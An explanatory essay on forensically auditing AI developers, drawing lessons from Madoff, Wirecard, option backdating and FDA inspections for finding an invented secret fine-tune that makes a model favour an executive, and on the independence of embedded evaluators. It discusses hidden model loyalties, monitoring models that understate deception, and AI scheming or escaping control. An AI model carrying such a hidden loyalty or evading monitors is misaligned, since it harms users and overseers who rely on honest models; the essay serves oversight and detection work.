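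A change of story is weaker evidence. Wright's explanations kept changing as experts disproved them, but an honest engineer may also correct a mistake after seeing an old log. The auditor should write down the first version, the later one and what the engineer had seen in between. Even a deliberate lie may have nothing to do with secret training, because the engineer might be hiding that they skipped a code review or accidentally deleted a colleague's work.

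## What do accounting fraud investigations teach?

Forensic accountants test explanations much as the judge in the Wright case did. They work out what a business really did with its money, usually because someone suspects that its accounts are false. Investigators have made well-documented mistakes, and an auditor of AI records could easily repeat several of them.

### Following one transaction to its source

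A financial auditor checks whether a company's accounts are right overall. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international standard on fraud, ISA 240. According to the board's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025), the company's managers and the people who oversee them are mainly responsible for preventing and detecting fraud. The auditor looks only for "material" misstatements, roughly those large enough to affect the decisions of someone who relies on the accounts.

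A financial auditor could miss the invented March fine-tune and still have done a good job, because it cost so little. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, it cost about $30,000, while the whole cluster cost about $22 million that month. An AI auditor therefore needs a different test of what matters, such as whether a job changed the weights of a released model, regardless of its cost.

A forensic accountant starts with a suspicion and follows particular transactions. Suppose an employee thinks that a company paid $90,000 to a data supplier that doesn't exist. The accountant begins with the entry in the books, then looks for the invoice, the contract, the person who received the data, the bank payment and the owner of the account that received the money. A dishonest employee could easily have written the invoice, but would find it harder to invent a colleague who used the data.

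Forensic accountants also assume that managers may override controls. A company might require two people to approve every payment, but a finance director can tell a junior employee to skip the second approval. Crowe's *Fraud Risk in the Financial Statement Audit* (2026) lists override, collusion and false documents among the things that distinguish fraud from honest error. Similarly, an AI company might block any training job without a registered run number but let a few senior people grant exceptions. The auditor should find out who those people are and examine their exceptions first.

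Financial auditors will soon have to pay more attention to fraud. The revised ISA 240 strengthens the requirements for scepticism throughout the audit and adds a "fraud lens" for assessing risks (IAASB, 2025). It applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so most of the first audits under it will cover 2027. The UK's version, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 240*, takes effect on the same date. But these auditors will be looking for material errors in the accounts, so a $30,000 job would remain too small.

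### Madoff and the records nobody requested

Auditors can check some of a company's claims by external confirmation, which means obtaining evidence directly from a third party. The PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, has a new standard for this, AS 2310. It covers financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025 and replaces a standard that was more than 30 years old. The Federal Register explains that under AS 2310 the auditor should choose the items to confirm, send the requests and receive the replies. If this doesn't produce reliable evidence, the auditor may need to use other procedures. The PCAOB's *Statement in Support of Adoption of New AS 2310* justifies confirmation on the grounds that evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than the company's own.

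The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) failed to get this kind of evidence about Bernard Madoff. Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones, and his firm sent clients records of share trades that never happened. Two of his programmers wrote software that produced false records, which the firm used to deceive the SEC and a European accounting firm, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Employees Of Bernard L. Madoff's Fraudulent Investment Advisory Business Sentenced* (2014). The SEC (2009) alleged that the false records included fake Depository Trust Company reports. That company holds shares for American brokers.

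After the fraud collapsed, consultants working for the SEC's inspector general obtained records from the real depository that contradicted Madoff's. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), Madoff's firm held 90,200 shares in 14 large companies at the depository on 26 January 2005. The firm's trade confirmations for a single client fund showed 35,682,300 shares in the same companies, almost 400 times as many.

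The SEC had several chances to discover Madoff's fraud, its inspector general told the Senate (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*). In 1992, examiners got the depository's records from Madoff instead of from the depository. In a later examination, staff drafted a letter asking another regulator for trading data but never sent it, having decided that reviewing the data would take too long. In 2005, a bank that Madoff said he used to clear trades replied that his account had no activity for the period in question, but nobody followed up. In 2006, Madoff gave the SEC his depository account number and thought it was "game over", the ABA Journal reports, but the SEC didn't check it.

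An auditor should therefore get important records directly from the outside party and follow up on any reply that doesn't fit. For example, a cloud provider can send the auditor its own copies of its invoices. If the invented company exports them from its finance system instead, the auditor is still relying on the company.

The SEC alleged that the computer Madoff's firm used to process clients' supposed trades lacked many of the programs that real trading requires. An examiner who asked to watch a trade, instead of reading a report about one, might have noticed that they were missing. Similarly, if an AI company says it tested a model with a particular program in March, an auditor can ask to watch an engineer run it.

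The depository could not have answered every question. The inspector general's consultants noted that Madoff also claimed to hold US Treasury bills, which might have been at foreign institutions outside the SEC's supervision. They also noted that private auditors could not see some of the trading data. An AI auditor without legal powers would often have the same difficulty.

Kotz found that the failed examinations encouraged more people to invest, and that Madoff mentioned them to hesitant investors. An AI company could use a superficial audit in the same way, so auditors who contacted no outside party should say so in their published findings.

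### Wirecard and the wrong witness

EY, the auditor of the German payments company Wirecard, asked two Asian banks about €1.9 billion that Wirecard reported holding there in trust accounts. The banks told EY that they could not match the account numbers to any accounts, according to Philstar's *Crisis deepens at Wirecard as auditor says $2.1 billion missing* (2020). On 18 June 2020, Wirecard announced that EY had found "spurious balance confirmations" for the money, according to DW's *Wirecard shares plunge as €1.9 billion goes missing* (2020). Both banks denied that Wirecard was a client, according to Fortune (2020). The Philippine central bank then confirmed that the money had never entered the country's financial system, according to DW's *Wirecard committed 'elaborate fraud' say auditors*.

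In earlier years, the money was supposedly at a bank in Singapore, and EY relied on a trustee who said he held it for Wirecard. The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) reports that critics have blamed EY for not requesting documents directly from the bank. EY has said that Singapore's bank secrecy laws required it to rely on the trustee. In 2016, Wirecard's managers scrambled to explain a statement from the trustee, but he then confirmed that he held the cash.

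A special investigator for the German parliament found a similar weakness in the 2018 audit. According to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*, EY did not have detailed enough data to check individual payments that Wirecard's Asian partners had supposedly processed. EY appeared to have checked the resulting revenue only through confirmations from those partners and the trustee.

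Germany's audit regulator later found "grave" and "repeated" violations of professional duties by EY. EY did not challenge the decision in court, but told the regulator that this didn't mean it agreed with the findings, PYMNTS reports. EY has also said that even the most robust audit might not uncover a fraud like this one. That claim has some merit, because a forger can imitate a bank's letter and a criminal can bribe someone at the bank to write a real one, as an expert told Fortune (2020). But The Irish Times' *German watchdog finds EY's Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (2024) reports that the presiding judge in the trial of Wirecard's former chief executive said EY could have acted differently, which would have exposed the problem more than a year earlier.

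An auditor should find out who actually holds the asset, get that party's contact details independently, and check some of the transactions behind the total. Suppose the invented company rents a cluster through a reseller, and the reseller writes that the cluster was idle on 14 March. The reseller may only be repeating what the company told it. The auditor should request that day's usage records from the firm that runs the machines.

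### Dates that were too convenient

In the 2000s, many American companies turned out to have falsified the dates on which they gave stock options to executives. A stock option lets someone buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. The lower that price, the more the option is worth. Some companies picked a day in recent weeks when the market price had been low and recorded it as the grant date.

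A single backdated option grant looks ordinary. In *On the Timing of CEO Stock Option Awards* (2005), the finance professor Erik Lie studied a large number of grants and found that share prices tended to do unusually badly just before a grant and unusually well just after it. The same pattern appeared in the part of the price movement that came from the market as a whole. Earlier research had suggested that executives arranged to receive options shortly before good news about their company, but this would not explain the market-wide pattern, because executives can hardly predict the whole market. Lie concluded that companies had probably chosen at least some of the grant dates afterwards.

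If a month has 21 trading days, a randomly dated grant has a 1 in 21 chance of falling on the day with the lowest price. The chance that six grants in six different months all do so is about 1 in 86 million, which is why this kind of evidence can be persuasive. For three grants the chance is about 1 in 9,300, but among 5,000 honest companies with three grants each, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will hit the lowest day every time. Investigators can use the statistics to choose which companies to examine, but they need emails, minutes and interviews to establish what happened.

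From August 2002, US rules required executives to report most grants within two business days, which made it hard to choose a convenient date from the past month. Lie and Randall Heron later found that the pattern was much weaker after this change and remained mainly where executives reported late. AI companies can make their records similarly hard to backdate by sending hashes of them to an outsider every hour.

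An AI auditor can also compare many dates at once. Suppose the invented company has approval forms for 200 training runs. On 185 of them, the approval date is anywhere from a day to six weeks before the run. On the other 15, all from the same team, it is exactly one day before. Perhaps that team always asks for approval at the last minute, or perhaps someone filled in the forms later using the scheduler's start times. The auditor should start with those 15.

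### Tests missing from a drug factory's results

Madoff and Wirecard reported assets that didn't exist. A company with a secret training run does the opposite by leaving a real run off its list. Checking what a company has reported, as an auditor does when asking a bank to confirm a stated balance, does little to reveal an omitted run. Drug-factory inspections are a closer parallel.

Drug makers test samples from each batch, often on instruments whose software keeps an audit trail, an automatic record of who ran, changed or deleted a test and when. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have found tests in these trails that were missing from the laboratory's official results. For example, staff might test a sample unofficially to see whether it would pass, then report only a later test. The FDA's 2018 guidance, *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP*, uses the phrase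 "testing into compliance" for repeating tests until one gives the desired result.

Inspectors can find tests missing from the official results by comparing those results with the instrument's records and asking about each extra entry. An AI auditor can compare the scheduler's jobs with the declared training runs in the same way.

Laboratories also have a good reason to run some extra tests, which is to check that an instrument works. FDA guidance advises them to do this with a standard solution instead of a sample from the batch. An AI auditor can make a similar distinction. An engineer can check a repaired machine by training on meaningless data for a few minutes, so a supposed "test job" that read the executive dataset and saved a checkpoint needs more explanation.

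The FDA has two advantages over an AI auditor. It has a legal right to inspect factories, and drug laboratories must keep complete data from their tests, so an unreported result can be a violation even if the drug is fine. AI companies generally have no comparable duty to list every training run, so an unreported run may not break any rule unless the company has promised the auditor a full list.

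### How do frauds come to light?

External audits did not uncover most known frauds. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) analysed 2,402 cases from a survey of certified fraud examiners. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15%, management reviews 13% and external audits 2%. More than half of the tips came from employees. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

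The 2% figure is the share of detected frauds that external audits found, not the chance that an external audit will find a fraud. The survey doesn't show how many frauds auditors had a chance to find or how many people they deterred from committing fraud.

The sample has other limits. Each examiner described only the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and the case counted only if the investigation was complete and the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible. Undiscovered frauds are missing, and they may well last longer than 12 months. The survey also covers only fraud by people against the organisation they work for. An employee who secretly altered a model to help one executive might fit that description, but a secret run that leaders had approved for the company's benefit would not.

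Senior people seem to be harder to catch. In the ACFE figures, frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, compared with 8 months for those by ordinary employees. Organisations with a formal way to report suspicions detected frauds after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months elsewhere. Those organisations may also have been better run in other ways, so the reporting system may not explain the whole difference.

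An AI auditor should still give employees a safe way to get in touch, because a tip that names server T-17, for example, can reduce a search of the whole company to one machine. But someone has to investigate what the tip alleges. According to Kotz, the SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff, and one person sent it several versions of a complaint, the last titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud". Two of the examinations that followed other warnings concentrated on front-running (trading ahead of clients' orders). The examiners looked for misuse of real trades, but the complaints should have led them to check whether the trades were real.

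### Who could confirm an AI company's records?

AI companies buy a lot from other firms, and some of these suppliers could confirm a company's records for an auditor, as a bank confirms a balance.

| Outside party | What it could confirm | What it probably could not |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | The machines that the company rented, with dates and accounts | Which model it trained on them |
| Chip seller | How many chips it delivered, and their serial numbers | Where they are now |
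| Power company | How much electricity each site used | Which jobs used it |
| Data vendor | Which datasets it sold, and when | Whether the company trained on them |

The auditor should ask open questions. If the company declares three cloud accounts and the provider confirms all three, there could still be a fourth, so it is better to ask the provider for every account that belonged to the company or its subsidiaries in March. Financial auditors looking for unrecorded debts similarly ask suppliers how much the company owes them, instead of asking them to confirm a figure.

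For example, chip sellers might report delivering 10,400 GPUs to the invented company, which lists only 10,000. The other 400 could have supplied almost 300,000 GPU-hours in March, enough for about 30 fine-tunes like the one on 14 March. Or the 400 might be broken, in storage or being returned to the seller.

Some of these firms are less independent than a typical bank. Microsoft, for instance, has sold computing to OpenAI while owning part of it. Such a provider has a reason to avoid embarrassing its customer, though a false statement to an auditor could also do it serious harm. Suppliers may also owe the company confidentiality, so the auditor should get the company's written permission to contact them before the examination starts. Otherwise the suppliers may refuse to answer, and the auditor may have to rely on an intermediary, as EY relied on a trustee instead of a bank.

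### Where the comparison breaks down

Financial accounts have an internal check that training records lack. Under double-entry bookkeeping, a company that pays $30,000 in cash for a server records $30,000 more in equipment and $30,000 less in cash. Someone who invents a sale therefore also has to invent a matching entry, such as cash or a debt from a customer, which an auditor can check with the bank or the customer. At Wirecard, about half the revenue and €1.9 billion in cash turned out not to exist, according to PYMNTS.

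A training run has no equivalent of the second entry in double-entry bookkeeping. The company uses GPU-hours to produce a checkpoint, but the checkpoint has no fixed value in GPU-hours that an auditor could compare with the recorded hours. The ledger's total has to be consistent with the number of chips, but the company can still assign an hour to the wrong project without changing that total. The auditor can match jobs with checkpoints, but the company supplies both lists.

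Some AI companies also own their data centres, so no cloud provider counts their GPU-hours, and the power company usually knows only the whole site's electricity use. If each GPU needs about one kilowatt, including cooling, the March fine-tune used about 10 megawatt-hours. The full cluster could use about 7,400 megawatt-hours in the month, so the job would account for little more than 0.1% of the electricity bill.

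Financial frauds also tend to become harder to sustain. A Ponzi scheme collapses when investors ask for more money than it has, as Madoff's did in December 2008. A model that secretly favours an executive needs no further money to keep doing so, so an auditor can't assume that a hidden fine-tune will eventually be exposed.

The invented fine-tune might involve no supplier, because it ran on the company's own chips and its dataset was news articles and an internal model's answers. None of the four outside parties in the table would have a record specific to that job. The auditor's best outside source might be the firm that hosts the company's code reviews, if the engineer used that service. The firm could confirm when it received the change of 12 March without relying on the date in the commit.

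## Who is qualified and independent enough to do this, and on what terms?

One person is unlikely to have all the skills needed to trace the March fine-tune from a commit to the model that customers use. A team would need at least these six.

| Skill | What it could catch in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Training engineering | A supposed test job that started from Checkpoint C and saved new weights |
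| Cluster operations | An export that leaves out one of the company's clusters |
| Security forensics | An administrator account that could have edited T-17's log |
| Data engineering | A script that told an internal model to write flattering answers |
| Interviewing | A story about full storage that the storage readings contradict |
| Evidence law | A log that no company engineer has certified |

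Most of these auditors can come from outside AI. Cloud providers employ people who run large clusters, banks employ security investigators, and fraud examiners regularly interview suspects. They would need a few weeks to learn what a checkpoint is and why one training run can produce hundreds of jobs. An audit needs such people as well as access. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has said of evaluators in general that their expertise and repeatable tests matter too (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

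### Training engineers without ties

Engineers with experience in large-scale training are the hardest auditors to find. Only a few companies train models on tens of thousands of chips, so most people who know how that work goes wrong learned it at one of them. They may still own shares in a former employer or have close friends there. Engineers who have never worked at one of these companies may also have a conflict of interest if they hope to be hired by one.

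Even an experienced engineer from outside the developer starts at a disadvantage. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders can feasibly learn. It argues that outsiders can still specialise in problems that aren't central to building a product, and apply what they learn at one developer to the next.

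The shortage matters less for a small job. The invented fine-tune used 256 GPUs, and the Olmo team trained its fully open model on up to 1,024. Someone from a project like that, or from a university cluster, could probably read the March run's configuration without much help. Examining a large pretraining run would more likely require a former employee of a big developer.

Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit work. They would also require auditors to disclose financial relationships, and they suggest that organisations form consortia when none has all the necessary expertise. In a consortium, a former employee of the audited company could explain how its training software works, while someone with no ties to the company decides what to search for and writes the findings.

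### Checking the AI that reads the records

Any audit team will need AI to read most of the records. Anthropic's first scan for hacking incidents selected 9.2 million transcripts, which would take one person about 380 working years to read at five minutes each. But the model that sorted transcripts for the investigators at OpenAI sometimes understated deceptive behaviour, so the auditor needs ways to measure what a model misses.

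One safeguard is to use a model from another developer. In the invented case, the company's released model is suspected of favouring the executive, so it would be a poor choice for searching the executive's messages. A competitor's model is less likely to have the same hidden loyalty, but it may still miss the same things because the two models were probably trained on much of the same text.

The company may also refuse to let the auditor send its secrets to a competitor's servers. The auditor could then run a model with downloadable weights on an isolated machine, though that model may be less capable than the best commercial ones.

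Using two models also lets the auditor roughly estimate how many cases both missed. If one finds 40 genuine cases of misuse and the other finds 50, with 32 on both lists, they have found 58 in total. The second model found 32 of the first model's 40 cases, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all cases, there are about 62 or 63, so four or five are still missing. This assumes that the models' mistakes are unrelated. If they tend to miss the same cases, the true number is higher.

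The auditor can also test the search by planting items for it to find. A colleague who isn't running the search writes 30 transcripts in which an employee uses the unlisted variant to draft contracts, adds them to a working copy and keeps a sealed list. If the model finds all 30, the auditor can be about 95% confident that it would find at least 90% of similar items. Real misuse may be subtler than anything the colleague thought of, so the model could still miss it even if it finds every planted item. The auditor should record the planted items in the custody log and remove them before counting anything.

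People should also read a random sample of the transcripts the model dismissed. If 300 of them contain nothing relevant, probably fewer than 1% of the dismissed transcripts are relevant. But 1% of 100,000 is 1,000, and the four employees might have had fewer sessions than that, so it is better to narrow the search first. The access logs reduce the search for the variant to about 1,500 requests, which one person could read in 50 hours at two minutes each.

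### Who has access in late 2026?

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began letting outside groups, called embedded evaluators, work inside the company for longer periods. These groups mostly study how models behave and whether safeguards work, and none has announced a search for secret training or misuse by executives. The terms they work under are still the best guide to what a forensic auditor might be able to negotiate.

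In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access, with company equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish without an Anthropic veto, though the company can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish. It was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

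OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. METR is checking OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a six-week pilot to review the company's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception.

The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies what happens inside models. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to an audit.

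| Arrangement | Who chooses the questions | What the outsiders can examine | What the company can keep out of the public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, for its own risk assessments | Internal information, with employee-like access | Certain sensitive details |
| METR at OpenAI | METR, but only about one training run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Confidential information |
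| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four agreed claims about whether models undermine their developers' control | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and monitoring records | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | An agreed topic, OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests, transcripts and safety documents | Non-public information and all results about internal-only models |

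METR's arrangement at Anthropic looks the most useful of these for finding an undeclared run. At OpenAI, METR can choose what to look for, but only within a run the company has already disclosed. An auditor of the invented company who was limited to February's reinforcement learning run would have no access to the fine-tune of 14 March.

Giving an auditor the same access as an employee might not be enough. Companies sensibly keep most employees from reading the finance department's cloud bills, their colleagues' sign-in records or the logs of who opened the stored weights. The auditor would need read-only access to records like these, and the right to query them without first telling the people who manage them.

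#### What the outsiders can publish

The invented company's unlisted variant would be an internal-only model. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce's staff can examine at least one such model but can't publish results about it. An auditor working on the same terms could find the variant on T-17 but couldn't tell the public about it.

Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also raise disputes there. Access to such a committee matters a great deal when the suspect is an executive, provided the executive has no influence over it.

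Apollo's terms contain a different restriction. Its staff can talk to OpenAI employees, but can publish what they learn only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is a reasonable precaution against publishing gossip, and an auditor should look for records that support an interview anyway. But a company is unlikely to attest to its own misconduct. If an engineer described the variant after the logs had expired, an auditor on these terms might have to leave out the engineer's account and report only that the company had refused to confirm it.

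OpenAI must also approve each of Transluce's embedded staff, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company needs some check like this before it gives outsiders access to its models, but it could use the same power to exclude an auditor with a reputation for being difficult. Transluce will report which requests for extra access OpenAI approved or declined. A forensic auditor should ask for the right to report those decisions and any refusals of staff.

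Mowshowitz welcomes these assessments but argues that they don't meet a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. Transluce likewise describes the access in its own pilot as "not comparable" to an employee's. It intends to return in early 2027 with broader access, but the details weren't final when it announced the pilot.

### The case for being inside

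Outside testers have often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so such testing could not have caught it. A model may also cause harm inside the company before its release. The risk also depends on things that testing the model won't reveal, such as whether the company monitors the model everywhere it runs.

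A forensic auditor who is present at the time can also gather evidence before it is lost. An auditor working at the invented company in March could have asked the engineer about the 14 March job while the engineer still remembered it and the short-lived logs still existed. An auditor who arrived in June would have to reconstruct what the engineer remembered and what the logs recorded.

An auditor who spends months in a company's office makes friends there and comes to rely on the company's goodwill. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

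Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of "auditing", because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could check. This is a serious objection to certifying that a model is safe, but a weaker one to searching for an undeclared fine-tune, because "these are all the runs that trained this model" is a claim that an auditor could disprove from records.

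### How independent is METR?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work alongside staff at some banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered "No" and made several complaints. The essay came out in September, a month before Anthropic announced METR's new access.

The most serious concern is personal ties. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

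These ties would matter more in a forensic examination than in METR's work on research speed. A friendship might make someone's judgement of research speed a little too generous, but in a search for a secret run, the friend might be a suspect or might reveal the search before the auditor has preserved the logs. Each member of a forensic team should therefore list their shares, relatives, past employers and close friends at the company, and someone outside the team should decide who has to withdraw. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would be a good way to settle part of the argument.

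The next complaint is about METR's funding. METR takes donations, but it accepts no funding from AI companies and refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. However, it makes significant use of free tokens, which let it run the companies' models without paying. Gyges points out that tokens are the main thing these companies sell. The investigation at OpenAI alone used about $400,000 worth of tokens.

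Gyges also traces an indirect link between METR and Anthropic's investors. Coefficient Giving, which funds much of the nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. METR's recent funding included $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research organisation, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR but admits having no proof. METR's rule on donations concerns employees of AI companies, so it doesn't resolve a complaint about their investors.

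Gyges is also right that METR is small. It has told the press it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, who also do research and work at other companies. Six people can't follow everything that happens at Anthropic, but they could investigate one suspicious training job, since three people with help from AI managed a much larger investigation at OpenAI.

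The hardest objection to answer is that Anthropic can remove METR. Bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't dismiss them. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, most recently over how the company described its research speed, so it does more than repeat what the company tells it. But it could disagree only because Anthropic had given it access. The arrangements at OpenAI have the same weakness, since the company could decline to renew Apollo's four-month arrangement or Transluce's six-week one.

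#### A review that depended on honest answers

METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows what happens when outsiders have to rely on the company's cooperation. METR assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, a draft internal critique and some sample data. METR also interviewed staff and had the company complete a checklist confirming assumptions the argument depended on.

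METR agreed that the risk was low but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. An earlier draft of its review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 and 9, after Anthropic had fixed many of the problems. That is a good result for a review meant to improve a report, but readers of the final version learn less about what was wrong with the original report.

The method works well against a company's mistakes but offers much less protection if the company is willing to lie. For example, METR asked Anthropic whether any employees had blown the whistle about the risk report, and a company with something to hide could have said no. METR also couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist, so employees couldn't read them and point out mistakes.

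A company would probably be under more pressure to choose a friendly reviewer if its models were clearly dangerous. A favourable review might then be worth billions of dollars, and a friendly reviewer would be an easy way to get one.

#### Who should pay?

Some evaluators don't take money from the companies they evaluate, but then someone else has to fund the work. Anthropic is paying Accenture, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it may have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a major developer. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government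 funding would be better.

Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair compensation. Without it, only organisations with generous donors could do the work, and those donors may have interests of their own.

Companies also pay their financial auditors, and EY's failure at Wirecard doesn't show that every such arrangement is corrupt. For a forensic examination, paying a fixed fee in advance into a fund the company doesn't control would remove one source of pressure, because the company could not withhold the last payment if it disliked a draft.

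### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine more of the company, whereas audits at lower levels mostly reach conclusions about a particular system.

AAL-1 matches best practice as of January 2026, when the proposal was made, and is its recommended starting point for advanced AI generally. AAL-2 audits use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the whole organisation. The proposal intends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. METR's access at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2 than anything available a year earlier.

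At AAL-4, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company. At the invented company, the auditor would have to rule out that several people had worked together to provide a consistent set of false records. That would take evidence outside the company's control, such as hashes deposited before the allegation and chip sellers' delivery records.

Because AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet, the proposal calls for research and early trials. People from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are among its many authors. They know this work well, but their organisations could benefit from more demand for audits.

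An audit also goes out of date. If the auditor accounts for every model on 30 June, someone could fine-tune another on 1 July. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to include the assumptions it depends on and to expire automatically when one of them stops being true.

### A legal duty to have an audit

Illinois will soon take part of the decision away from the companies. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

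A legal duty would partly address the complaint that a company can dismiss its evaluators. It would help less if the company could replace an auditor who asks awkward questions with a more agreeable one. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement to prevent this. A yearly audit also would not necessarily include a forensic examination.

Rules about who is competent to do this work are much less developed. Brundage and colleagues recommend a tiered accreditation programme with specialty endorsements. They also recommend an oversight body, modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke auditors' accreditation. In September 2026, Anthropic said there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. This will help readers judge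 how freely Transluce could work, but AEF-1 doesn't test technical skills such as reading a scheduler log.
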